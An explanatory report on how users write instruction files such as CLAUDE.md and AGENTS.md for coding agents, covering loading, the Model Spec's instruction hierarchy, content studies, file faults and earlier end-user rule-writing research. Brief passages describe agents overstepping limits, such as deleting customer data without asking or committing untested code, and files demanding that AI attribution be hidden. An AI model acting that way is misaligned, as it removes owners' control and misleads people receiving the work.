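# How ordinary users write behavioural rules for AI agents, and whether the rules work

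## Instruction files: what they are, who writes them and how an agent receives them

An instruction file is a plain-language text file of standing guidance that an AI agent receives at the start of its work. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by using tools such as a file editor, a command line or email. The file's name depends on the product. Anthropic's Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex and several other coding agents use AGENTS.md, and the code editor Cursor uses Cursor rules. Each instruction in the file is a rule that requires, forbids or permits an action. Researchers also call the files context files or manifests.

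Writing an instruction file takes no programming. The author types ordinary sentences, usually under a few headings, and saves them in the right folder. Getting the effect the author wants is harder and depends partly on how the text reaches the model.

### What a coding agent does, and why people repeat themselves to it

A coding agent is a model plus a harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, runs its tools and applies permissions. Bolin (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, describes how the two work together in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A user types a request, say for a diagram in the project's introductory page. The harness combines the request with other text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints the page. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs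 it, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a final answer. The main result is usually the files the agent has changed on the user's machine.

Such agents can now do much more than write code. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists what Claude Code could do as of November 2026, including running commands, operating a browser in which the user is already logged in, scheduling its own later work and delegating to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run.

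A developer who explains a project's habits in conversation, however, may have to explain them again in the next session, because each new Claude Code session "begins with a fresh context window", according to Anthropic. The context window is the text a model can take in at once. Anthropic therefore describes CLAUDE.md as the place for whatever the user would otherwise re-explain, and suggests adding to it when the agent repeats a mistake or the user retypes a correction from the last session. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a memo from the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives typical entries. One is "we use yarn, not npm". Another is that the team does not care about backwards compatibility when it reorganises code, which an agent could not reliably work out from the code itself.

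Instruction files are easy to confuse with automatic memory and settings files. Claude Code's automatic memory consists of notes the agent writes for itself. When a user says "always use pnpm" in conversation, the agent adds this to its notes and leaves CLAUDE.md unchanged. The settings file also sits among the project's files, but the harness applies it mechanically, while the text of an instruction file goes to the model as what Anthropic calls "context, not enforced configuration".

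### How common the files are

*On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025) found 838 CLAUDE.md files created between 24 February and 16 June 2025 on the code-hosting site GitHub. They were in 806 repositories (a repository is a project's files and their change history). A later paper, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined 8,370 repositories that coding agents had already contributed to and that had at least five stars, GitHub's mark of approval from other users. Of these, 1,925 (23%) had a CLAUDE.md, an AGENTS.md or the equivalent file for GitHub Copilot in their top folder.

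The 23% figure is rough. The team searched only repositories where agents were already in use, so the share across all software was presumably much lower. They did not look for Cursor rules or for files in deeper folders, so the true share among the repositories they searched was probably higher. The count is also about a year old, and the field changes quickly. By February 2026, "basically all" coding assistants had a main rules file, according to the Thoughtworks memo.

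### From the folder to the model

The harness finds the files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four places for a CLAUDE.md: a company-wide file that the IT department installs, a personal file for all of one user's projects, a shared file for a project team, and a private file for one project. Claude Code loads those that apply, including any in the folders above the one where the user started it. It loads files in subfolders only when the agent opens something there. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex takes the personal file first, then at most one file from each folder, from the project's top folder down to the current one.

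An agent may fail to load a file without the file's author noticing. Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or private CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. So a developer who adds a private file with a single personal preference can stop their own Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md. Users can check what was loaded by running a command in Claude Code that lists the files, or by asking Codex to summarise its current instructions.

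The harness then joins the files into one text, from general to specific. If two files contradict each other, both rules normally stay in. OpenAI tells users that files nearer the current folder override the others "because they appear later in the combined prompt". Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, also says that the closest file takes precedence, but warns that products differ in how they find and combine files. Anthropic warns that if a personal rule and a project rule conflict, "Claude may follow either one". "Override" therefore describes how the model is expected to behave, since the harness only puts the rules in order.

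According to Bolin, the model in Codex first receives a system message from OpenAI's server, the list of tools and the product's own instructions. It then receives a message about permissions, followed by the user's instruction files, a note of the current folder and finally the request. Although instruction files load automatically in every session, Codex and Claude Code both deliver them as user messages, the same kind of message as the request that the person types, so the files have no special rank.

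### Which instruction wins

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave and assigns every instruction a level of authority. The right-hand column below shows how the levels apply to a coding session.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | In a coding session |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | No help with building weapons, whatever the file asks |
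| System | OpenAI's rules for a product or a kind of user | Extra safeguards for users under 18 |
| Developer | Whoever builds a product on the model | Codex's message about permissions |
| User | The person using the product | The instruction file and the typed request |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context can override | A default tone or style |
| None | Tool output, web pages, quoted text | A line in a downloaded file that asks for passwords |

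Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one, and within a level a later message overrides an earlier one. A user whose file specifies pnpm can therefore type "use npm this time" and expect the agent to comply. Kearns reports the same for AGENTS.md in general, where explicit user instructions override the file.

The bottom row implies that a rule's authority can depend on how the agent receives it. A rule arrives as a user message if the harness loads it, but as tool output if the agent opens the same file with a tool. Read literally, the Spec gives tool output no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some.

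This ranking describes how models are meant to behave. The harness attaches the roles, but the model has to apply the ranking, and how well it does so depends on its training. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions and partly because it does not cover every situation. The Spec also applies only to OpenAI's models. Anthropic says that the model in Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and tries to follow it, with "no guarantee of strict compliance", and that a user's rule may compete with guidance the product adds. For example, Claude Code has its own instructions for commits, which a user who works differently can turn off.

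Writing a rule in a file helps it survive a long conversation. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may leave out instructions the user gave only in conversation. Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and adds it to the context again.

### Who writes the rules

Three groups of people have reason to write standing rules, and the evidence covers them very unevenly.

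Professional developers write for a codebase they often share with colleagues. The GitHub counts mostly cover these developers. The five-star threshold was meant to exclude toy projects, and the average age of repositories when they adopted an instruction file was between about 2 years 8 months and 4 years 4 months.

People with little training who build software with agents are harder to find, because a first app may have no stars or may never be made public. Writers on the subject often speak of "vibe coding", which Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues describe as telling an agent how the result should feel rather than giving it concrete objectives. But trained programmers can work this way too. For rules, it matters more whether the person writing them can read the code and commands well enough to notice when the agent breaks one.

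People who use agents for email, travel or purchases may never see an instruction file. They put their standing preferences in a product's custom instructions or memory, or repeat them in conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec includes two examples of this kind of use. In one, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a list of bookings before it spends anything. In the other, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant suggests archiving them. OpenAI wrote both to illustrate intended behaviour, so they are not evidence of what customers write or how agents act on it.

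Other kinds of evidence also have limits. Product documentation describes the software regardless of who uses it. Tests of agents on programming tasks show how the agents behave on those tasks, and apply to managing an inbox only by analogy. Interviews and laboratory studies can include people without technical training, but they describe only their participants and the system those participants used.

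### A file with seven rules

Suppose a small online shop keeps the following CLAUDE.md. The shop and the file are both invented.

1. Use pnpm, not npm.
2. Run the tests before you commit.
3. Write clean code.
4. Do not refactor code unrelated to the task.
5. Never commit secrets.
6. Never run `npm publish`.
7. Ask before deleting customer data.

The programs pnpm and npm install packages of ready-made JavaScript code. Committing records a change in the project's history, and refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does. Secrets are passwords and access keys. The command `npm publish` uploads a package to a registry, which is public by default, so strangers can download the package. Real files also contain other material, such as build commands and descriptions of the code, but these seven rules are enough to show how differently rules can work.

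Anthropic advises people to write instructions "concrete enough to verify". Rule 1 meets this standard because a session log shows which program the agent ran. Rule 3 does not, and Kearns uses the same words, "Write clean code", as an example of advice that gives an agent no information about what a particular project requires. Kearns would also want rule 2 to specify which tests to run and from which folder. Applying rule 4 requires knowing where the task ends, and applying rule 5 requires recognising a secret.

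Rule 6 doesn't cover `pnpm publish`, which does much the same thing as the command it forbids, and an agent following rule 1 might well use it. The Model Spec tells models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, so a model that notices the gap should avoid `pnpm publish` too.

Rule 7 is the most awkward to apply. Suppose the owner types "clear out the accounts nobody has used since 2023". That message may itself give permission, which would settle the matter, or it may be exactly the kind of request the rule was written for. The rule's wording doesn't settle which reading is right, though the Spec's email scene favours asking, because deletion is hard to undo.

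### Four meanings of "works"

If the owner now asks whether the file works, that could mean any of four things.

The owner may want to know whether the agent follows the rules. Compliance means that the agent's behaviour matches a rule in a situation where the rule applies, so a month in which nobody had any reason to publish a package gives no evidence of whether the agent complies with rule 6.

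Compliance does not show that the rule caused the behaviour. The shop's folder probably contains a file that pnpm creates, and an agent that sees it might choose pnpm even without rule 1. To find out, someone has to run the same task with and without the rule. Kearns proposes a version of this test for every line, asking whether knowing it would change what the agent does.

A rule can also change behaviour without improving the work. Task success means that the work passes the tests set for the task, whether or not the agent followed the rules. An agent can run the shop's tests before every commit, as rule 2 requires, and still fail to fix the fault it was given. It can also break rule 4 and deliver a program that works, but with many unwanted changes that the owner has to review.

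The last question is whether anything would stop the agent from breaking the rule. Soldani distinguishes instructions in a project file, which are preferences, from permission rules, which are controls because the harness enforces them whatever the model produces. If rule 7 exists only as a sentence in CLAUDE.md, the shop's agent could still delete customer data without asking, even if it has asked before every deletion so far.

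## What people write in instruction files, and the faults that build up

The seven lines in the shop's CLAUDE.md require different things of the agent, though they look alike. Instruction files mix four kinds of text, each with different faults.

| Kind | What it gives the agent | The shop's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A description of the project, such as where the website's code is | None |
| Command | Something to run, and when to run it | 2 (tests before committing) |
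| Convention | A standard that the work should meet | 1 (pnpm), 3 (clean code) |
| Limit | A boundary on the agent's own conduct, including when it must ask | 4 (unrelated refactoring), 5 (secrets), 6 (`npm publish`), 7 (customer data) |

Conventions and limits are the easiest to confuse, since people phrase both with "always" and "never". A reviewer can usually correct a breach of a convention later, because conventions concern the work the agent produces, but limits concern what the agent does while working, and breaking one can do immediate damage. Strangers may already have downloaded the published package, and the deleted customer data may be gone. Breaking Rule 4 does less harm, because unrelated refactoring mostly wastes the owner's time.

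Some lines belong to two kinds, such as Rule 1, which reads as an order but also records that the shop's project uses pnpm. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, "Use print() for progress messages". This line becomes false when the code changes but still reads as an order.

### Mostly facts, commands and conventions

More than half of the shop's rules are limits, which makes its file unusual. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 repositories and took a random sample of 332 to label by hand. Two people independently marked each file with whichever of 16 topics applied. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest.

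Testing was the most common topic, covered in 75.9% of the files. It was followed by how to write the code (70.8%), the structure of the software (68.1%), the development process (65.1%) and how to build and run the program (63.0%). These are mostly facts, commands and conventions. About a quarter (24.1%) described the agent's role or how it should behave. The median length was between 336 and 535 words, depending on the product, and the team describes the files as generally long and hard to read.

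In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2026) counted lines to measure how much people write about each topic, not only how many people mention it. They studied 401 repositories with Cursor rules, most of them popular projects. They developed their categories by hand on 30 repositories and then had a language model label the rest. Descriptions of the project took up 35% of the lines, general guidelines 33%, conventions 15% and examples 9%. Only 8% of the lines were directives about how the model should respond, and half of the repositories had none.

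Many of the general guidelines resemble rule 3, such as "Maintain module separation of concerns", which means keeping parts of a program that do different jobs separate. Jiang and Nam remark that any experienced developer already knows this kind of advice. They also found that 28.7% of all lines were exact duplicates of other lines in the sample. People had copied them from templates, from the documentation of tools they used or from similar projects. Directives to the model, which most concern the agent's behaviour, were duplicated more often than descriptions of the project, so they were among the lines least tailored to it.

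The rules developers write may also differ from the ones they consider important. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, extracted 7,310 rules from 83 projects and surveyed 99 practitioners. The practitioners rated constraints on the software's architecture as highly important, but the files mostly contained low-level rules about workflow and formatting. The survey and the files came from different samples, so the gap does not show that individual developers neglect their own priorities.

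These studies mostly describe established projects. The exception is *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026), which covers 12,110 files in an older Cursor format from 11,427 repositories. Most of these repositories (68.5%) had a single contributor, and the median repository had only 29 commits. The team suspects that many were toy projects, made to try out Cursor or to learn.

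Even so, the contents were similar. The team read 65 files closely, 14 of them in Cursor's newer format, and labelled each passage. Code quality and engineering practice made up 30.4% of the labelled passages, and project structure and configuration 18.3%. The sample is too small to represent all 12,110 files, but nothing in it suggests that people working alone write a different kind of file.

### How rare limits on conduct are

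Several of these papers report that security rarely comes up, but their percentages count different things. The largest and newest study, *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), analysed 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 repositories, as they stood in August 2026. About half (20,210) were instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and the rest included settings and files for particular tasks. Two language models classified the text, and the team checked the results against files it had labelled by hand.

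| Study | Share that concerns security |
|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 14.8% of 332 files |
| Jiang and Nam | 34% of 401 repositories, but 2% of lines |
| Sun and colleagues | About 4.4% of labelled passages in 65 files |
| Gao and colleagues | 16.7% of 20,210 instruction files (includes privacy) |

The figures are more consistent than they look, because a repository counts towards the 34% if a single line in any of its Cursor rules mentions security, and some repositories have thousands of lines. Together, the studies suggest that perhaps one file in six or seven mentions security, and that those files contain little about it.

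Security instructions are also a poor proxy for limits on the agent. *Agent READMEs* illustrates them with one that explains which users of a program can see which services. An agent could know this fact about the software and still commit a password. Rule 7 does limit the agent, but it has more to do with consent than with security.

Gao and colleagues come closer to measuring limits, although they set out to study ethics. They searched instruction files for statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, whatever the writer's motive, so "ask before you push" counts as accountability. They found accountability in 17.0% of files and reliability and safety in 13.0%.

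The team then read samples closely. Of 95 files on accountability, 60% required the agent to get a person's approval before going ahead, most often before applying changes or taking steps that were irreversible or affected others, such as committing, pushing or deleting, and 41% told it to leave a decision to the person. One file tells the agent to stop and report missing settings "rather than working around it". Only 16% called for a person to review the result.

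These 95 files came from every type of configuration file. Across all types, 20.6% of configuration files mentioned accountability. If the sample is typical, about one configuration file in eight contains a rule like the shop's rule 7. This rough estimate suggests that most projects that use agents do not write down when the agent must ask.

Some of the missing limits may be elsewhere. Developers can put them in a skill, a file of instructions for one kind of task that the agent loads only when needed. Accountability appeared in 36.3% of skills, about twice the share for instruction files. Developers can also block an action in the project's settings, or they may be content with the product's own safeguards. A file without limits is therefore weak evidence that its author doesn't care what the agent does.

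### Values written as rules

Some people also write moral or social values into their files. In *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) present six examples from 25 repositories that they sought out and inspected for this purpose. They chose the examples to motivate further research, so the paper doesn't show how common the practice is.

The examples vary greatly in how much they give an agent to act on. One file asks the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", and Treude and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would do differently. "Write clean code" has the same weakness. Another file asks for fair software and tells the agent to try the program with names such as John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, looking for different outcomes when the qualifications are the same. An agent can run that test, and a person can check whether it did.

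A test for bias seems to be unusual in instruction files. Gao and colleagues read 93 files that mentioned fairness, and none dealt with discrimination or bias. The files asked for translations, support for screen readers and wording that non-experts could understand. Most rules in the study concerned developers, maintainers and contributors. Fewer concerned users of the finished software, and rules about wider society were rare.

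Most of the files that mention crediting AI require the agent to disclose its part in a contribution, but some require it to leave no trace, including one that says "Nothing carries AI attribution". An agent that follows an instruction file acts on the file author's values, which may conflict with what the people who receive the work would want to know.

### Six common faults

Software engineers use the word "smell" for a sign that something is probably wrong, even if it causes no error yet. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists six smells in instruction files, drawn from 14 online articles that include guidance from Anthropic and GitHub. The researchers checked one file from each of 100 popular repositories and detected at least one smell in 91 of them.

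| Fault | Meaning | How the team detected it | Detected | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context bloat | The file is too long | 200 lines or more | 42 | No check needed |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for a rare task load in every session | Language model | 35 | 29 |
| Lint leakage | Rules repeat what an automatic checker enforces | Language model | 62 | 58 |
| Blind reference | A line points to another document without explaining its purpose | Language model | 16 | 14 |
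| Init fossilisation | The agent generated the file and nobody revised it | Only one commit | 24 | No check needed |
| Conflicting instructions | Two rules contradict each other | Language model | 28 | 16 |

"Lint" comes from linters, programs that check code for style errors and common mistakes. If a linter already rejects lines over 80 characters, a line-length rule in the instruction file takes up the agent's attention for little gain. "Init" is short for `/init`, a command that makes a coding agent write a first version of the instruction file.

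Some faults are plain mistakes. One project's file tells the agent to create new components in one folder and, under another heading, in a different one. Other faults, such as excessive length, are a matter of degree. The longest file had 1,477 lines in 27 sections, including a 22-line list of product features that would fit better in the introduction for human readers.

The figure of 91 appears to include the false positives, which were most common for conflicting instructions, where the author who checked them rejected 12 of 28. That author reviewed only what the model had flagged, so nobody knows how many faults it missed. For lint leakage, the model was given the instruction file but not the project's linter settings, so it could be used to identify rules that linters usually enforce, but not to tell whether this project had a linter that enforced them. Someone without such a linter might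 have good reason to keep the rule.

The test for init fossilisation is even cruder, because it counts any file with a single commit, including one that somebody wrote carefully by hand and had no need to change. But the team found that all 24 projects had remained active after adding the file, so the files had time to go out of date.

The study shows that files depart from published advice, but it did not test whether agents did worse work as a result. The list also has no entry for vague rules such as rule 3.

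The list also fits limits badly. By the standard for skill leakage, rule 7 looks misplaced, because most of the agent's tasks involve no customer data. But if the owner moved the rule to a skill, the agent would have to load that skill before deleting anything, and it might fail to do so when the rule was needed.

### Why files grow

Context bloat usually builds up over time. In a sample of 100 later edits to instruction files, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and 19 removed instructions (an edit could do more than one). A typical edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words.

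People often add a rule because the agent has done something wrong. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, about 78% of developers said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a new prohibition and leaving the existing rules as they were. The team also looked at project histories, where they could establish the reason for 511 of 1,540 rule changes. The most common reasons there, however, were adding new constraints (29%) and adding background information (26%).

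The two findings may be compatible. The researchers classed a change as a correction if it added a prohibition or if its description mentioned a fix. If a developer responded to a mistake with a positive instruction and described the change as "update rules", the researchers would not have counted it as a correction.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime (+226%). People seldom removed instructions one at a time. Two thirds of removals (67.2%) came in rewrites where a single commit deleted at least three quarters of the file. After these rewrites, the files grew faster than before.

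Chakrabarti's explanation is that deleting a rule safely requires knowing why someone added it. If the shop's owner has forgotten the reason for rule 4, they could delete it and see what happens, but a problem might appear only on certain tasks, or only after someone deleted another rule that had the same effect. To be certain, the owner would have to test every combination of rules, whereas adding a rule takes a minute. Seven rules have 128 combinations, and the 39 instructions in the study's median file have about 550 billion.

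The paper puts this into a simple model. The chance *h* that someone deletes an instruction at age *a*, measured in commits, is roughly

*h*(*a*) ≈ *e*^(−*ba*) × *s*(*a*)

where *s*(*a*) is the chance that the instruction is no longer needed and *e*^(−*ba*) is the chance that its reason is still recoverable. The data give *b* ≈ 0.22, so the chance of recovering the reason halves about every three commits. Because that chance shrinks so fast, the yearly or monthly total of deletions can never catch up with the additions, even if many old rules become useless. Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted individually. A project that added four instructions per commit would keep about three of them until someone rewrote the whole file.

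The deletion records partly support this account. Older rules were deleted less often than newer ones, the opposite of what one would expect if people removed rules because they had gone out of date. People were also 1.33 times as likely to delete their own instructions as someone else's, as one would expect if they remembered the reasons for their own better. But nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered, so forgetting is an inference from what they deleted.

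Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment using language models in place of human maintainers. Each model had to build up a prompt for writing tasks with hidden requirements, such as using a certain word exactly five times, and received only vague feedback on what had failed. Some of the models could attach a note to each instruction explaining why they had added it. After 51 rounds, prompts without notes were 211% larger than the reference prompt, while those with notes were 1.4% larger. Both kinds of prompt met 44% of the hidden requirements.

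This is good evidence that losing the reasons can make a prompt grow, at least when models maintain it. It is unclear whether notes would change people's habits as much. People recorded a reason for only 0.9% of the instructions in the repositories. The shop's file might say, "Never run `npm publish`, because the package contains our suppliers' prices". A later owner who had moved the prices elsewhere would then know that they could delete the rule.

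A file also grows only if somebody maintains it. In the small projects that Sun and colleagues studied, 67.3% of files never changed after they were created. A beginner's file may be more likely to stay unchanged than to grow to hundreds of lines.

### Rules that outlast their reason

A rule can become unnecessary when the agent improves. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, looked for such rules in a personal collection of files for job applications, language study and administrative deadlines. Three agent products worked on the files daily. Over six weeks, the author recorded 118 failures. The author responded to 23 of them by adding or editing a written rule, and to 38 with a program or technical setting. For the other 57, the author only corrected the affected document.

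The main AGENTS.md grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. The author then imposed a size limit, and the file shrank to less than half its peak, but most of the rules had moved into skills and files in subfolders. The combined total rose from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366, fell by about a third after a manual clean-up, and then started to grow again. A test of the main file alone, like the 200-line threshold, would have shown an improvement while the agent's rules as a whole were still growing.

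To find out whether old fixes still mattered, the author recreated the tasks behind five past failures and ran each one on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without it. The agent completed four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the failure did not occur even without the fix.

Only one of the three cases actually tested removing a written rule. The agent had once quoted a decision that a later log entry reversed, and the author had added a rule to check the newest entry first. In the new runs, the agent checked the newest entry every time, with or without the rule. In another case, the fix under test was an automatic check, so a written ban stayed in place throughout. In the third case, the agent never attempted the dangerous command that the fix was meant to block.

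So the study identifies one rule that may no longer be needed, based on six runs. The original failures had also happened with other models and products, so it is hard to attribute the change to a model upgrade. The growth also came partly from the author's policy of turning every mistake that might recur into a rule or an automatic check, with no procedure for retiring old ones.

The method may be more useful than the result. All 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so someone who had noted the task that prompted a rule could cheaply check whether the rule was still needed. The method suits harmless mistakes best, because three clean runs would do little to reassure a shop owner thinking of dropping rule 7.

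### Files outside programming

All the content studies draw on public GitHub repositories, and their counts don't record whether a file's author can program. The studies also leave out the custom instructions that people save to their private accounts in chat products. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's files cover everyday matters, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also writes programs to check the agent's work. This evidence can't show what people without technical training write, or whether their files develop the same faults.

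Personal assistants would make the question harder to study. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the files behind OpenClaw, software for running such an assistant. Behavioural rules and priorities go in AGENTS.md, notes about the user's tools in TOOLS.md, and the assistant's persona, tone and boundaries in SOUL.md. A limit such as "ask before deleting emails" could reasonably go in either AGENTS.md or SOUL.md. The agent can also modify its own configuration, so a researcher would have to work out whether the user or the agent wrote the limit.

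## What earlier research found when non-programmers wrote rules for machines

Ko, Abraham and colleagues observed in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (2011) that most programs are written by people whose expertise is not in programming. One of their examples is a teacher who builds a spreadsheet to save time on grading. Researchers call this end-user programming, which means giving a computer lasting instructions for one's own purposes without being a professional programmer.

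Writing a rule for an agent differs from asking it to write a program, though the two are easy to confuse. If a shop owner types "build me a page for returns", the request is finished once the page exists. If the owner adds "Ask before deleting customer data" to CLAUDE.md, that sentence remains as an instruction and will apply in situations the owner has not thought of yet. The definition excludes the professional developers who write most public instruction files, but it includes the shop owner if writing an instruction file counts as programming.

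### Is an instruction file a program?

There are good reasons to call writing rules for an AI agent a kind of programming. A rule stays in force after its writer has stopped thinking about it, so the writer has to foresee when it should and should not apply. Writers also debug their files by watching the agent do something wrong, changing a line and trying again. In *Expressions of Expertness*, Inglesant, Sasse and colleagues (2008) made a similar case for access policies, which determine who may use which data or machines. They argued that writing a complex policy is more like end-user programming than like ordinary work with menus and buttons, because the writer must turn an informal plan into something a computer can apply.

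The argument against comparing spreadsheet formulas with rules for AI agents is that the two are interpreted differently. A formula has a fixed meaning, and a misspelt function name produces an error. If a sentence in CLAUDE.md is incomplete, the model fills the gaps with the most likely meaning instead of rejecting it, and may fill them differently the next time.

Both arguments are sound, but one concerns how people write the rules and the other concerns how the machine interprets them. Like a programmer, a person writing an instruction file must decide in advance what should happen in cases that have not come up. However, the machine that receives the file doesn't behave like a programming language. Earlier findings about what people leave out of their rules should therefore apply fairly well to instruction files, while findings about grammar and punctuation mostly should not.

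### If this, then that

People without programming experience seem to use rules naturally. Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers (2001) asked schoolchildren to describe how the game Pac-Man should work, and most of the children's statements were rules or responses to events, in the form "when this happens, do that". In a second study, adults and children described how to process tables of data. They tended to give one instruction for a whole group, whereas many programming languages would require a step for each member.

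Trigger-action programming uses the same if-then form. The user picks a trigger and an action, and the system carries out the action whenever the trigger occurs, as in "if the front door opens, turn on the hall light". Ur and colleagues (2014) found that such rules could express most of what participants in an online study wanted from a smart home. In a separate test with 226 people, inexperienced users quickly learned to build rules with several triggers or actions.

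Getting the rules right is harder. *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that users often fail to write a completely correct rule on the first try and so have to debug it. To do that, they must be able to tell what the rule will do. Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, tested this ability in 153 people online. They identified ten classes of bug, which involved the order of events, timing or users' wrong expectations of the system. They showed participants ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug, and asked what each rule would do. For most of these classes, participants found it harder to predict the behaviour of a rule that had the bug.

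This makes rereading a less promising way to catch mistakes. The faulty rules misled participants even though they had not written the rules and so had no intentions of their own to read into them. An author may do worse, because they know what the rule was supposed to mean.

### Events and states

Huang and Cakmak (2015) found that users often confused two kinds of trigger, events and states. An event happens at a moment, such as the door opening. A state lasts for a while, such as the door being open.

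The confusion matters most when a rule has two triggers. Given the rule "if I get home and the sun sets, turn on the lights", a system that treats both triggers as events will turn on the lights only if the owner walks in exactly at sunset, which almost never happens. The owner presumably meant an event (getting home) and a state (it being dark). "If" can introduce either, so the wording doesn't alert the author to the problem.

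Better wording may help, though the evidence is mixed. Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) found some evidence that explaining how the system evaluates rules helps people spot those that won't produce the desired result. Their second study, a small observational one, suggested that writing WHEN for events and WHILE for states helps people tell the two apart. In a later study of 85 non-programmers, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (2025), participants preferred "when" for events, but it may be no better than "if" at helping them distinguish events from states. That is unsurprising, since English uses "when" for both, as in "when the door opens" and "when it is dark".

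The same ambiguity affects rule 2 in the shop's file, "Run the tests before you commit". Read literally, the rule requires an event, running the tests at some point before the commit. Suppose the agent runs the tests, sees them pass, changes two more files and commits. It has followed the literal rule, but the version it committed is untested. The owner almost certainly wants a state, in which the tests pass on exactly the code being committed.

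### Half an hour for a few permissions

The study by Inglesant and colleagues is the closest of these to writing an instruction file, because its participants typed their rules as sentences. It concerned PERMIS, a system that controls access in Grid computing, where institutions share computers and data over a network. The team interviewed 45 researchers and others who used or ran such resources. They then built an editor that accepted a restricted form of English, such as "Managers and owners can print on LPT1", and had 17 people try it.

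None of the 17 participants was a security specialist, but all were highly computer-literate. They included researchers in physics and medicine, four computer scientists and six people who ran a library's computer systems. If anything, people with no technical background would do worse than this group did.

The main task was to write a small access policy for a database of names, dates of birth, addresses and postcodes. Clerks could add and change all of these, analysts could see only dates of birth and postcodes, and owners could read everything but change nothing. Fifteen of the 17 people produced an accurate, working policy within 45 minutes and ten attempts. The average for all 17 was about 36 minutes and 6.6 attempts. Practice helped, as seven people without Grid experience averaged under 13 minutes and 2.5 attempts on a second, very similar task.

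Some of the trouble was with grammar. The editor required "Owners can read from Name" and rejected "Owners can read Name". It also rejected references to anything the user had not already defined, which was tedious but kept typing errors such as "databsae" out of the policy.

Other mistakes were more fundamental. Several participants tried to set permissions on the whole database, although the task depended on treating its fields differently. The team warns that people who define groups too broadly may grant more authority than they intend. Many participants also confused giving a person a role with giving a role its permissions, even though the example text beside the editor showed twice how to give a person a role.

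Inglesant and colleagues point out that people in charge of a resource can usually say whether a particular person should have access to it, but find it hard to state a general rule that gives the same answers. The team cites an earlier study of people who ran websites but did not program, who could usually devise a simple scheme for controlling access, though almost always an incomplete one. In the interviews, resource owners who found no easy way to express what they needed had settled for all-or-nothing policies.

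PERMIS handled incomplete policies by refusing anything they did not expressly allow. In an earlier study of its menu-based version, people were unsure whether they also needed to write prohibitions. When people wrote their policies in sentences, nobody tried to write prohibitions, even though the task included an explicit one. The authors count this as a clear success for natural language.

The shop's owner cannot rely on a default of that kind. A gap in an access policy usually shows up as something that fails to work. For example, analysts left out of a PERMIS policy are locked out and complain. But if CLAUDE.md doesn't mention refunds, the agent may issue one unless its training or the harness prevents it, and the owner may discover the gap only afterwards.

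### Four recurring errors

Several of these difficulties recur across systems. *Usability Challenges in Security and Privacy Policy-Authoring Interfaces* (Reeder, Karat and colleagues, 2007) lists five that people face when they write security and privacy policies, including grouping, terminology, default rules and conflicts between rules. For instruction files, the findings can be summarised as four errors that an author can look for.

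| Error | How it appeared in earlier systems | In the shop's file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing exception | Access schemes that covered the simple cases only | Rule 7 does not say what to do if nobody is there to answer |
| Unclear trigger | Events confused with states | Rule 2 does not say how recent the test run must be |
| Unstated scope | Permissions set on a whole database when its fields needed different ones | Rule 7 does not say whether a test copy of the customer list counts |
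| Conflict | One rule locks a door and another unlocks it | Rule 3 may call for tidying that rule 4 forbids |

Conflicts are hard to see because each rule looks sensible alone. In the door example, from *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), two rules share a trigger, but one locks the door and the other unlocks it, so the user may believe that the door is locked when it isn't. Similarly, rules 3 and 4 ("write clean code" and "do not refactor code unrelated to the task") don't conflict until the agent has to work in a file full of untidy old code.

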